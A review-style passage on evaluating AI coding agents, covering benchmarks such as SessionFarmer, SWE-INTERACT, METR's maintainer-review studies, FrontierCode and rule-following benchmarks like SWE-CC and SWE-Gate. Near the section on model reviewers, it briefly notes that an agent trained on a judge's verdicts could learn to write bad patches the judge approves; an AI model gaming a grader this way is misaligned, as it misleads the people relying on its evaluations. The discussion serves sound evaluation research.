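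Models can be consistent in this kind of review. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Claude and GPT models rated every check in the fail-to-pass tests of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. The two groups of models largely flagged the same tasks, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers then repaired 184 task descriptions. But the models' agreement doesn't prove that a task is fair, because models that already know a public project may all find a requirement obvious that a newcomer could not have guessed.

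If reviewers drop every task on which solvers disagree, they will lose many tasks in which local knowledge is hard to find. It might be better to keep a requirement whenever a reviewer can point to the sentence or lines of code that settle it, even if most solvers overlook them.

### Descriptions from whole work sessions

Developers who work with coding agents now write down much that they used to say aloud or keep to themselves. Meta's Harvest draws on records of these conversations, but only those with a single request. Lu and colleagues wanted to include longer pieces of work, so they built SessionFarmer, which turns whole conversations into tasks.

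SessionFarmer looks for commits made close together during the same conversations with an agent. A language model discards any conversation that didn't contribute to the code and groups the rest into "work episodes", each with one goal. Another model reads the full transcripts and writes a list of requirements, citing the messages that support each one. It includes only what the developer asked for or explicitly approved, and leaves out anything the developer later withdrew. It uses the gold patch only to check which requirements the developer and the agent finished.

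In 87.6% of the resulting tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first. Lu and colleagues also tested how many requirements a description misses when its writer sees only part of the record. For 34 tasks that spanned several conversations, descriptions written from the opening message contained 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for those written from the whole first conversation and 75% for those written from all the conversations. Some of the remaining 25% were questions unrelated to changing code.

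The system also has to write tests, because 57.9% of the gold patches in its public benchmark, CropChat, don't touch a test file. One model makes faulty versions of the gold patch, each breaking one requirement, and the tests must catch them all. Then an agent that has seen neither the tests nor the gold patch attempts the task. If its solution looks right but fails, or looks wrong but passes, the model that wrote the tests revises them.

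On 30 tasks where this process led to revisions, the first drafts of the tests rejected 68% of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct patches, often because they required details of the gold patch. The final, looser versions rejected 34%, but they also accepted 24% of incorrect patches, up from 8%. Writing new tests doesn't by itself avoid the pylint problem.

Four engineers reviewed 28 tasks that SessionFarmer had made from their own work in a private repository. They accepted the description in all 52 reviews that reached it. This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but weaker evidence that they are complete, since people notice errors more easily than omissions.

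SessionFarmer's requirements come from what the developer said, whereas many of SWE-Bench Pro's come from the reference solution. An agent therefore still has to find out how the code works and what its conventions are. But it receives at the start everything the developer explained over several messages, so it never has to work out what to ask. The tasks are still hard. The best agent, Kimi K3 in the Codex harness, passed 39.3% of the CropChat tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 25% to 26% of them, depending on the harness, and 16% to 21% of the tasks from the private repository. There are only 56 private tasks, so its lower pass rate there could be due to chance.

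### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person who made the request. The agent can ask it for missing details during the work, so the opening request can stay short without making the tests unfair.

Wu and colleagues built SWE-Together from 109 recorded sessions, selected from 11,260. The agent starts with the real user's first message. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user compares what the agent has done with what the original user wanted. It usually stays silent but can ask a question, redirect the agent or add a requirement. Four people who compared simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

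SWE-Together also counts how often the simulator has to correct the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63% of its runs with an average of 1.38 corrections, and MiniMax 2.7 completed 40% with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger agents need less steering. But the simulator corrects an agent when its work is wrong, so agents that fail more often would tend to receive more corrections anyway.

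Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *SWE-INTERACT*. They gave agents each of 75 tasks from existing benchmarks in two versions and graded both the same way. In one version, the agent got the full description at the start. In the other, it got a vague request, and a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually while inspecting the agent's code.

| Model | Full description | Simulated user |
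|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The way a request is presented can therefore halve a score even when the code and the grading stay the same. Sonnet 4.6 lost less than 3 points, while Opus 4.8 lost 24. The top two models remained the top two. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last to third, but the bottom three scores are too close together for their order to mean much.

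Raghavendra and colleagues analysed 287 failed attempts and found that programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up only about 14%. In another 12%, the simulator had never mentioned the requirement, so the agent was not at fault. The vague opening therefore tests an agent's memory over a long conversation at least as much as its ability to find out what the user wants.

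The score also varied with the model that simulated the user. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. The six-task difference could be chance, but GPT-5.5 also inspected the agent's work four to five times as often and gave more detailed feedback. The simulated user normally imitates a terse, demanding senior developer. With a more neutral character who gave requirements when asked, Opus 4.8 solved 29.3%, still far below its score with the full description.

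Newer benchmarks vary how the simulated user behaves. In a preliminary run on 11 tasks, *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found that agents broke working code more often when the user's requirements were loose or kept changing. *UserSWE* (2026) argues that an evaluator has to specify both what the user reveals and how they speak. Otherwise, two benchmarks could use the same tasks and tests but measure different things.

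A simulated user can also provide only the information its makers have given it, such as a session log or a full task description. It could tell an agent about the accountants' telephone call only if someone had made a note of it. A company that builds its own evaluation could interview the colleague who knows the billing service best and give the answers to the simulated user. The agent would then have to ask for that knowledge, as a new programmer would, instead of reading it in the task description.

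## Review by maintainers

A patch can follow a fair description and pass every hidden test, yet still be rejected by the team. On an open-source project, maintainers are responsible for the code, and a change is mergeable if they would accept it into the main version. Maintainers check that a change works, but they also care how easy it will be to maintain. On the billing service, a colleague who knows the code would probably reject a charity exemption that came with its own rounding function, even if every invoice was right.

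METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with this kind of review.

### A first look at 18 larger changes

METR's first comparison, from August 2025, used 18 tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. METR had already used the tasks in a trial of AI's effect on experienced developers, and the tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, passed the tests from the original human changes 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

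METR's own staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

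Every patch had at least three of these problems. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing patches mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken.

One stdlib task was to write a function that extracts part of a string while treating a compound emoji as a single character. The human programmer called an existing function to count the characters. The agent wrote its own helper to find every boundary between characters, and added three input checks that aren't in the human's version.

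Four passing patches are too few to support percentages, and a result of 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. METR also points out that both projects are mature and have unusually strict standards for documentation and tests. A company with looser standards might have accepted some of these patches.

### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). Together, these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The reference solutions average about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the August study.

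The maintainers reviewed 47 gold patches and 296 patches by five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch. Different versions of the same fix came in separate batches, and METR found no sign that the maintainers grew harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again.

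The main analysis counts a patch as accepted only if it passed the hidden tests and the maintainer would merge it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the projects really had merged all of them. If reviewers turn down nearly a third of changes that were good enough at the time, a low acceptance rate for agents may partly reflect the reviewers. METR therefore divides by the human rate:

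adjusted rate = share of the agent's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks and the gold patches on 68%, the agent's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because every gold patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the five models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their work on about 23% of tasks before the adjustment and 33% after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged over four in ten of the patches that passed the tests.

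The adjustment has its own weaknesses. The 68% is based on 47 gold patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error estimates don't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true human rate were 55%, and about 30 if the rate were 81%. The gap is real, but its size is rather uncertain. Maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches as code already in their project. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the adjustment is too small and the gap is somewhat overstated.

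The gap also varied widely between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest figure comes from one maintainer, so we can't tell whether the project or the person was stricter. Either way, a company can't estimate how many patches its own reviewers would accept by subtracting 24 points from a benchmark score.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

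Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could in principle have caught the first two faults, but mostly not the third.

Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the failures became less serious. On many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

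This affected the ranking. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
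| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers. The time horizons behind these rankings are uncertain, because SWE-bench's tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts only the broad finding that time horizons are much longer when judged by tests than by maintainers. Still, a team choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on test scores alone would not have known that reviewers might object to one more than the other.

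It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference drops to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap appears to have narrowed.

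### What the March study leaves open

Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments. Human contributors normally get several rounds of review, and the gold patches had already been through theirs. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and a single comment such as "use the existing function" might have made some patches mergeable. But whoever writes that comment has to know that the function exists, and on a bespoke system only a few people may know that.

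The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that usually run on a proposed change, because METR had to restore old versions of the code, though they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR had not prompted the agents to write tests, so it asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which makes the comparison easier for the agents.

The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and models have improved for more than a year since. The 24-point gap was measured on models that almost nobody would now choose for serious work. To find out whether it persists, someone would have to pay maintainers to review several hundred more patches, and again for the next generation of models.

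### Writing down a maintainer's standards

FrontierCode tries to avoid repeated review by having maintainers write down their standards once, in a form that software can apply to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers built 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's written guidelines on testing, formatting and style, much as it would from an instruction file.

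The grading combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check what the code does, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules.
- The grading software runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A new test that passes both before and after the change doesn't test the change. This catches empty tests but not all weak ones, since any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code.
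- Limits on scope restrict which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that an edit stays within, say, one function.
- For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's solution, so that a different function name or error message doesn't cause a failure. This would have solved the problem with `get_annotation` in pylint. The risk is that the model adapts away a real fault as well.
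- For qualities such as readability, a language model reviews the patch against a question the maintainer has written.

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one that would stop the merge, and a non-blocking one is more like a reviewer's suggestion. If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

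score = 0 if the patch fails any blocking criterion, and otherwise Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion, which is usually close to the score. On the full set of 150 tasks, Cognition (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8%. If both come from the same runs, the patches that passed earned about 93% of the available points, so the model lost few points on non-blocking criteria. The score therefore depends mainly on which criteria the maintainer classifies as blocking.

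Each task's author tests the criteria by acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to pass with a bad solution, then writing a sound but unusual solution to see whether it fails. The author must also produce four solutions with scores spread across the range. Lu and colleagues say this process cut errors by 81%, but they describe that figure in two ways. In one place, it is the reduction in incorrect patches accepted, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. In another, it is the reduction in all misjudged patches, compared with other leading benchmarks.

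### A patch that works and still fails

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, and then use it for every warning.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through one call, along these lines:

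```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text, and no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version will send the whole warning there, while the second will send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. Somebody will then have to find and fix each case in the code.

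The maintainer made this criterion blocking, so Opus 4.8 got zero for patches whose user-visible behavior was correct. The criterion is fair, since the request was to use the function for every warning and the second line is plainly part of the warning. Whether failing it deserves a zero is more debatable. Plenty of reviewers would have left a comment and merged the patch after the agent made the correction, which might take a minute.

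An evaluator could also turn this objection into an ordinary test by pointing `LOG_WARNING()` at a file and checking that the full message arrives there. Such a test would check whether the patch still works after a likely future change. Someone has to guess which changes are likely, and maintainers are well placed to do so.

### FrontierCode's scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. On the 50 hardest, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best model with freely available weights, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8% on the three sets. Because each set contains the next, simple subtraction gives approximate scores for each third of the benchmark:

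| Model | Easiest 50 tasks | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

The same model, graded in the same way by the same people, could have scored 87% or 13% depending on which tasks they published. The low headline figures at launch therefore do not show that agents rarely write mergeable code. The two models differ by only 8 points on the easiest third of tasks, so a team with mostly simple requests might barely notice the difference.

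Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on FrontierCode 2.0, the October 2026 version, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines, so its scores can't show how much models have improved since June.

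Cognition says that in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Checks on the tasks often found overlooked cases in the merged code, including a security hole that Cognition reported to the project. FrontierCode's standard therefore seems to be higher than the one real changes have to meet. Measuring the difference would require grading the merged human changes by the same criteria, as METR did when it resubmitted gold patches to maintainers. Lu and colleagues give no such figure for the first version. Without it, a score of 45% can't be taken to mean that maintainers would merge 45% of an agent's patches.

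Cognition also has a stake in the results, since it sells Devin and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9%. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the tasks in version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3, the model it is built on, should have shrunk on the new tasks, but it was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. That is mildly reassuring, as is the fact that Cognition published its own model's fall in the ranking.

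Outsiders can't check much more than this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard instead of running the models itself. It does add that models run in different harnesses, including Devin, and that an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Both details affect how to read the figures.

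### When maintainers disagree

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, the changes their own projects had merged, but they judged these patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable on average and put about 85% of them at 80% or more. The rejections could suggest that maintainers' verdicts are closer to taste than to measurement, but the maintainers mostly agreed that the patches were nearly ready and differed over the final details.

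METR also counted the agent patches that were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable to maintainers. Most objections about style wouldn't keep a patch below this low threshold, yet the agents' scores were still about half of their test scores. Disagreement over small points therefore can't account for most of the gap between maintainers' reviews and the tests.

METR never had two maintainers review the same patch, so it isn't clear how much their judgments differ. The two from scikit-learn split the work. Some of the rejected gold patches may have met the project's standards at the time, which have since been raised, and others might have been accepted if the automated checks had been running. A team could measure how much its own reviewers disagree by giving two of them the same twenty patches, which would take little effort.

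FrontierCode removes this noise by writing one maintainer's view into the criteria. Judging every patch by the same standard makes comparisons between models much fairer, but it doesn't make the standard more correct. If another maintainer of jsonschema would have accepted the mixed warnings, the benchmark can't reflect that.

Another objection is that the standards for documentation and clean code may become obsolete. METR raised this in 2025, noting that agents type faster and hold more in short-term memory than people do, so untidy code might hinder them less. For example, an agent asked to move the jsonschema warnings to a file could find every stray `std::cerr` in seconds. METR thought it somewhat unlikely that documentation and clean code would stop mattering, since they seem useful for any large project, whoever maintains it.

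Some of the maintainers' complaints would probably matter less if only agents read the code. Formatting rules exist largely for human readers, so a team could relax them. Duplicate logic would still cause problems, because an agent that edits quickly can still miss a second copy that looks nothing like the first. A patch that breaks the accounts export would also still be unacceptable.

### Whether a model can do the reviewing

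A company that wants to grade thousands of patches can't have its senior programmers read them all. FrontierCode uses language models for part of its grading, but the maintainer decides what matters and writes the questions, and the model only answers them. "Does each multi-line warning go through a single call?" is much easier to answer than "Would you merge this?", because someone who knows the project has already done the difficult part, which is noticing that the issue matters.

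Asking a model for the whole verdict is riskier. Opus 4.8 wrote the mixed version of the warnings every time, so it may well accept that version in someone else's patch. On a bespoke system, a model reviewer also starts with the same gap in its knowledge as the agent, so it would probably miss the mistakes that gap causes.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often their model's grades match the maintainers' own, and METR left open how well models could judge messier or more subjective work. Simple agreement rates can be misleading. In METR's March data, approving every patch would have matched the maintainers' decisions on 68% of the human patches, and rejecting every patch would have matched them on about 60% of the agents' patches that passed the tests. A model judge that agrees with maintainers 70% of the time may therefore be little better than one that gives every patch the same verdict.

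A better comparison is with a second maintainer. If two people who know the billing service agree on 80% of patches, and a model agrees with each of them about as often, the team loses little by letting the model review most of the patches. The team would have to repeat the check when it changes either the coding agent or the judge, since a new agent may make mistakes that the judge was not tested on. Repeating it would be especially important if anyone trains an agent on the judge's verdicts, because the agent could learn to write bad patches that the judge approves and only a maintainer would catch.

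## Finding and following a project's conventions

Maintainers often reject working patches because the code ignores the project's standards, and an agent can produce such a patch in several ways. Suppose that on the billing service, every sum of money has to go through one rounding function. An agent that writes its own may have failed at any of four steps:

- Locating the relevant code. It never opened the file that contains the company's function.
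- Discovering the rule. It saw the function but didn't notice that every other total uses it.
- Judging that the rule applies. It knew the rule but assumed that an invoice without tax had nothing to round.
- Obeying the rule. It knew that the rule applied and broke it anyway.

Better search tools help an agent that never finds the function, and a line in an instruction file helps one that doesn't notice the rule, but neither does much for an agent that has read the rule and breaks it. A company can't determine which of these problems it has from a single compliance rate. The rate can also overstate an agent's ability to find and follow rules, because the agent may comply with a rule it never found if it happens to write code that way.

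### Locating the relevant code

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how well agents find code, separately from whether they solve the task. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 public repositories and four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers favoured tasks that few agents had solved and changes that were large or scattered. For each task, experienced developers started from the gold patch and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on. They marked an average of about 460 lines in four files per task. GPT-5 then attempted the task using only the marked code, to check that nothing essential was missing, and another developer removed any code the task didn't need.

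If *G* is the marked code and *A* is the code the agent retrieved, then

recall = |*G* ∩ *A*| / |*G*| and precision = |*G* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|

The table shows both figures, counted in lines, for four models in the same simple harness on a 500-task subset.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
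| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

Even GPT-5 missed about four in ten of the marked lines, and most of what it read was irrelevant. The two models with higher recall also resolved more tasks, but four models are too few to show much. All four are from 2025, so newer ones may search better.

Agents also lost track of relevant code after opening it. On a scale where 0 means no loss, *ContextBench* measures this loss at 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.43 for the other two models. Naur's second group of compiler programmers similarly overlooked facilities that were described in the documents they had.

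More elaborate harnesses made little difference. GPT-5 resolved between 45% and 51% of the tasks with each of five harnesses, and the simplest one, which only runs shell commands, had the highest recall of lines. But the repositories are public, so a model may already know their layout. The results also provide little evidence about conventions. The developers would probably have trimmed out a sibling function that shows how the team logs exemptions, because an agent can pass the tests without reading it.

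Another way to test an agent's grasp of a system is to ask it questions. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains 284 tasks, 124 of which are questions about public code that a programmer might ask before changing it. The agent has to run the software as well as read its code. For each question, experts list the facts that a full answer must contain, 10.5 on average. A language model checks the answer against this list, and the answer fails if any fact is missing.

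One question is why SimpleLogin, a service that hides users' email addresses, sometimes sends a reply to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the database, created two contacts with the same reply address and showed a reply reaching the wrong person. It still failed because it never tried a reply that matched no contact.

The best system in the original study answered 40.8% of the questions fully. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, Claude Opus 5 leads with 63.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 59.1%. The margins of error are about 5 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The judge is also a Claude model, so its scores could be biased towards other Claude models.

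The all-or-nothing scoring makes agents look less knowledgeable than they are. If an agent met each of the 10.5 requirements independently, a 63% pass rate would mean meeting each one about 96% of the time. An answer with one omission is still useful for most purposes, but one that omits another place that computes tax leads directly to a faulty change.

*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that a common failure on the benchmark's 70 refactoring tasks was to change a function's callers in one location and miss others that needed the same change. Success depended strongly on whether the agent had found every file that needed editing.

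### Looking up written rules

Many projects publish rules for contributors, so an agent could simply read them. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, test whether agents do. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, turns the documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified into programs that check an agent's work:

1. They start from each project's guide for contributors, follow its links and add files such as pull request templates and AGENTS.md.
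2. A language model splits the text into single obligations, each with a condition for when it applies. For sympy, one rule is that when the agent makes a commit, the first line of its message must have at most 71 characters. This step produced 1,759 rules.
3. They keep only mandatory rules that a contributor can follow and that leave evidence behind, which reduces the total to 823.
4. A model writes a short program for each rule. The program has to give the right verdict on three invented cases: one that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply.
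5. Two engineers independently examined 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2% of them.

An agent can't rely on general good practice to satisfy these rules, since only 12 of the 823 resemble a rule in another project. Some rules conflict between projects. Django's guidelines call for an issue number in the commit message, while those of Flask, another web framework, forbid one.

The agents worked on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and also had to commit their changes and write a pull request. The prompt told them where to find the project's rules and asked them to look there before starting. Across four models and two harnesses, the agents resolved about 83% of the tasks and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. By another count, limited to runs that resolved the task, agents broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 applicable rules, or 34%.

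In one of these runs, an agent's patch to Django passed the full test suite but broke one of the project's conventions. The agent's new test used `self.assertTrue(all(...))`, but Django's guide requires `assertIs(x, True)` for checking Boolean values, because `assertTrue` accepts anything that Python treats as true, such as the number 1 or a non-empty string. Breaking the rule made no practical difference here, because Python's `all()` only ever returns `True` or `False`.

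Agents tried to fetch the rules in 28.9% of runs and obtained at least some of the text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled the response. In one harness, GPT-5.6 Luna looked for the rules in 76% of its runs and Kimi K2.5 in under 4%. Yet Luna followed a smaller share of the applicable rules than any other model, so looking for the rules did not ensure that a model followed them.

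To see how much of the problem was discovery, Dang and colleagues then put each project's rules in a local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by 8.75 points on average. The share of the original violations that this removed is

8.75 / 43.1 ≈ 20%

This rises to roughly a quarter after adjusting for the runs in which agents had already found some rules or never opened the file. Most violations therefore seem to come from the later steps, in which an agent with a list of up to 167 rules has to work out which ones apply and then follow them.

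Some of the remaining violations come from faulty checks. The engineers rejected about one in eight of the checking programs they examined, and 64% of all the programs only approximate the rule they check. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the 43.1% may also overstate the problem for the best agents.

### Establishing that an unwritten rule exists

When a convention is unwritten, an evaluator first has to show that it exists. Code within a project is statistically predictable, so there are many patterns to consider, but any one of them may be accidental. Three recent projects look for stronger evidence, either in how the whole codebase behaves or in what reviewers have objected to.

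*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a tool that treats each possible convention as a hypothesis and searches for counterexamples. Its example is Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Jinja's "filters" are small functions that process a value, and some take a list and return a single value.

1. RepoNorm notices that two filters, `first` and `random`, both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. It proposes that every filter that reduces a list to one value does so.
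2. It collects all the functions in the file that defines the filters and examines how each handles an empty list. `last`, `min` and `max` agree with the hypothesis, but `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty piece of text.
3. It narrows the rule to filters that select an item from the list. `sum` and `join` no longer count against it, because they combine items instead of choosing one.
4. It checks the project's history. When programmers reorganised these filters, they kept the behaviour, which suggests that they meant it.

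RepoNorm also avoids counting the same evidence twice. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so their agreement reflects a single decision by a programmer. If important questions about a rule remain open, RepoNorm sets it aside for a person to review. In a sample of the rules it accepted by default, 86% were correct. That is good enough to be useful, but if a team adopted all of them without reading them, about one in seven of the rules it gave its agents would be wrong.

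Reviewers' comments are more direct evidence, because someone cared enough to object. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, from pull request discussions. A language model extracts each design suggestion and checks later commits to see whether the contributor adopted it. It then groups suggestions about the same problem into one constraint, which lists the acceptable options and when each is suitable. People then checked which constraints were relevant to which tasks, leaving 1,787 constraints across 495 tasks from six projects.

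A Django bug shows what these discussions can add. Some database queries returned duplicate results, so a programmer added a call to `distinct()`. The patch passed the tests and was merged, but developers later reverted it because it didn't handle duplicates properly with the PostgreSQL database. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that uses `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the task to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test for the task.

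An agent could have learned of the failed fix from the project's history, so it is fair to test whether the agent finds it. The reviewers' final discussion took place after the base commit, so the agent could not have read it. If a constraint appears only in the review of the change that solved the task, an agent can satisfy it only by good judgement or luck.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from review comments. It keeps only requests that a reviewer stated explicitly, and drops those about formatting, naming or documentation. One such request comes from Pydantic, a library for checking data. A contributor's implementation of a new feature changed a public format, and the reviewer pointed out that this would break code written for the old one, so the contributor switched to a compatible design.

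SWE-Gate then moves the rule to another project. An agent looks for a place where a similar rule would make sense, introduces a bug there and writes one test for the bug and another for the rule. It must also write one repair that fixes the bug but breaks the rule, and another that fixes the bug and follows the rule. These repairs show that the rule is separate from the bug and that a programmer can follow it, but not that the second project ever had such a convention. The agent under test gets the rule in writing, so SWE-Gate measures whether it follows a stated rule, without testing whether it could have found the rule itself.

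Neither kind of evidence is conclusive alone. A review comment may express one person's taste, while a count of existing code can favour something the team is phasing out, like the billing service's old tax function. If a reviewer has recently written "please use the new one", an evaluator should believe the comment but ideally confirm it with someone on the team.

### Judging that a rule applies, and obeying it

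In one of RepoNorm's test tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash followed a rule in existing code but didn't apply it to new code that also needed it. The task used tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Tiktoken's main function catches an error that certain malformed characters cause, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. The task was to add a way of encoding text in chunks while keeping the repair in the existing path. The agent kept it there, but its new path for chunks called the same underlying encoder without the repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks but would fail on malformed text.

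SWE-Gate isolates rule-following better than the other benchmarks because each task gives the agent one rule that certainly applies. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34%) broke the rule. The tests may have wrongly failed some of these repairs, since the description of each rule deliberately omits the implementation and a test could require a detail that the description leaves open, as the pylint test did with `get_annotation`. Even so, 34% is a high rate for an instruction the agent has just received.

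Reminders also help only modestly with design decisions. Agents passed the tests on 70% to 76% of the tasks that SWE-SHIELD takes from SWE-bench Verified, but their design satisfaction rate across the whole benchmark was only 33% to 50%. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the design constraints. When Yu and colleagues told agents which constraints were relevant, the violation rate fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%. A language model judged whether agents satisfied the constraints, so the exact rates are less certain than SWE-Gate's.

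He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents do better when given RepoNorm's findings. They gave three small models 121 tasks from six Python projects, with 160 norms in total. "Behavioural" norms concern what the program does, such as compatibility with older code. "Contribution" norms concern what should accompany a change, such as tests, documentation and a changelog entry (the changelog lists the changes in each release). The table shows average compliance, with each task counting equally.

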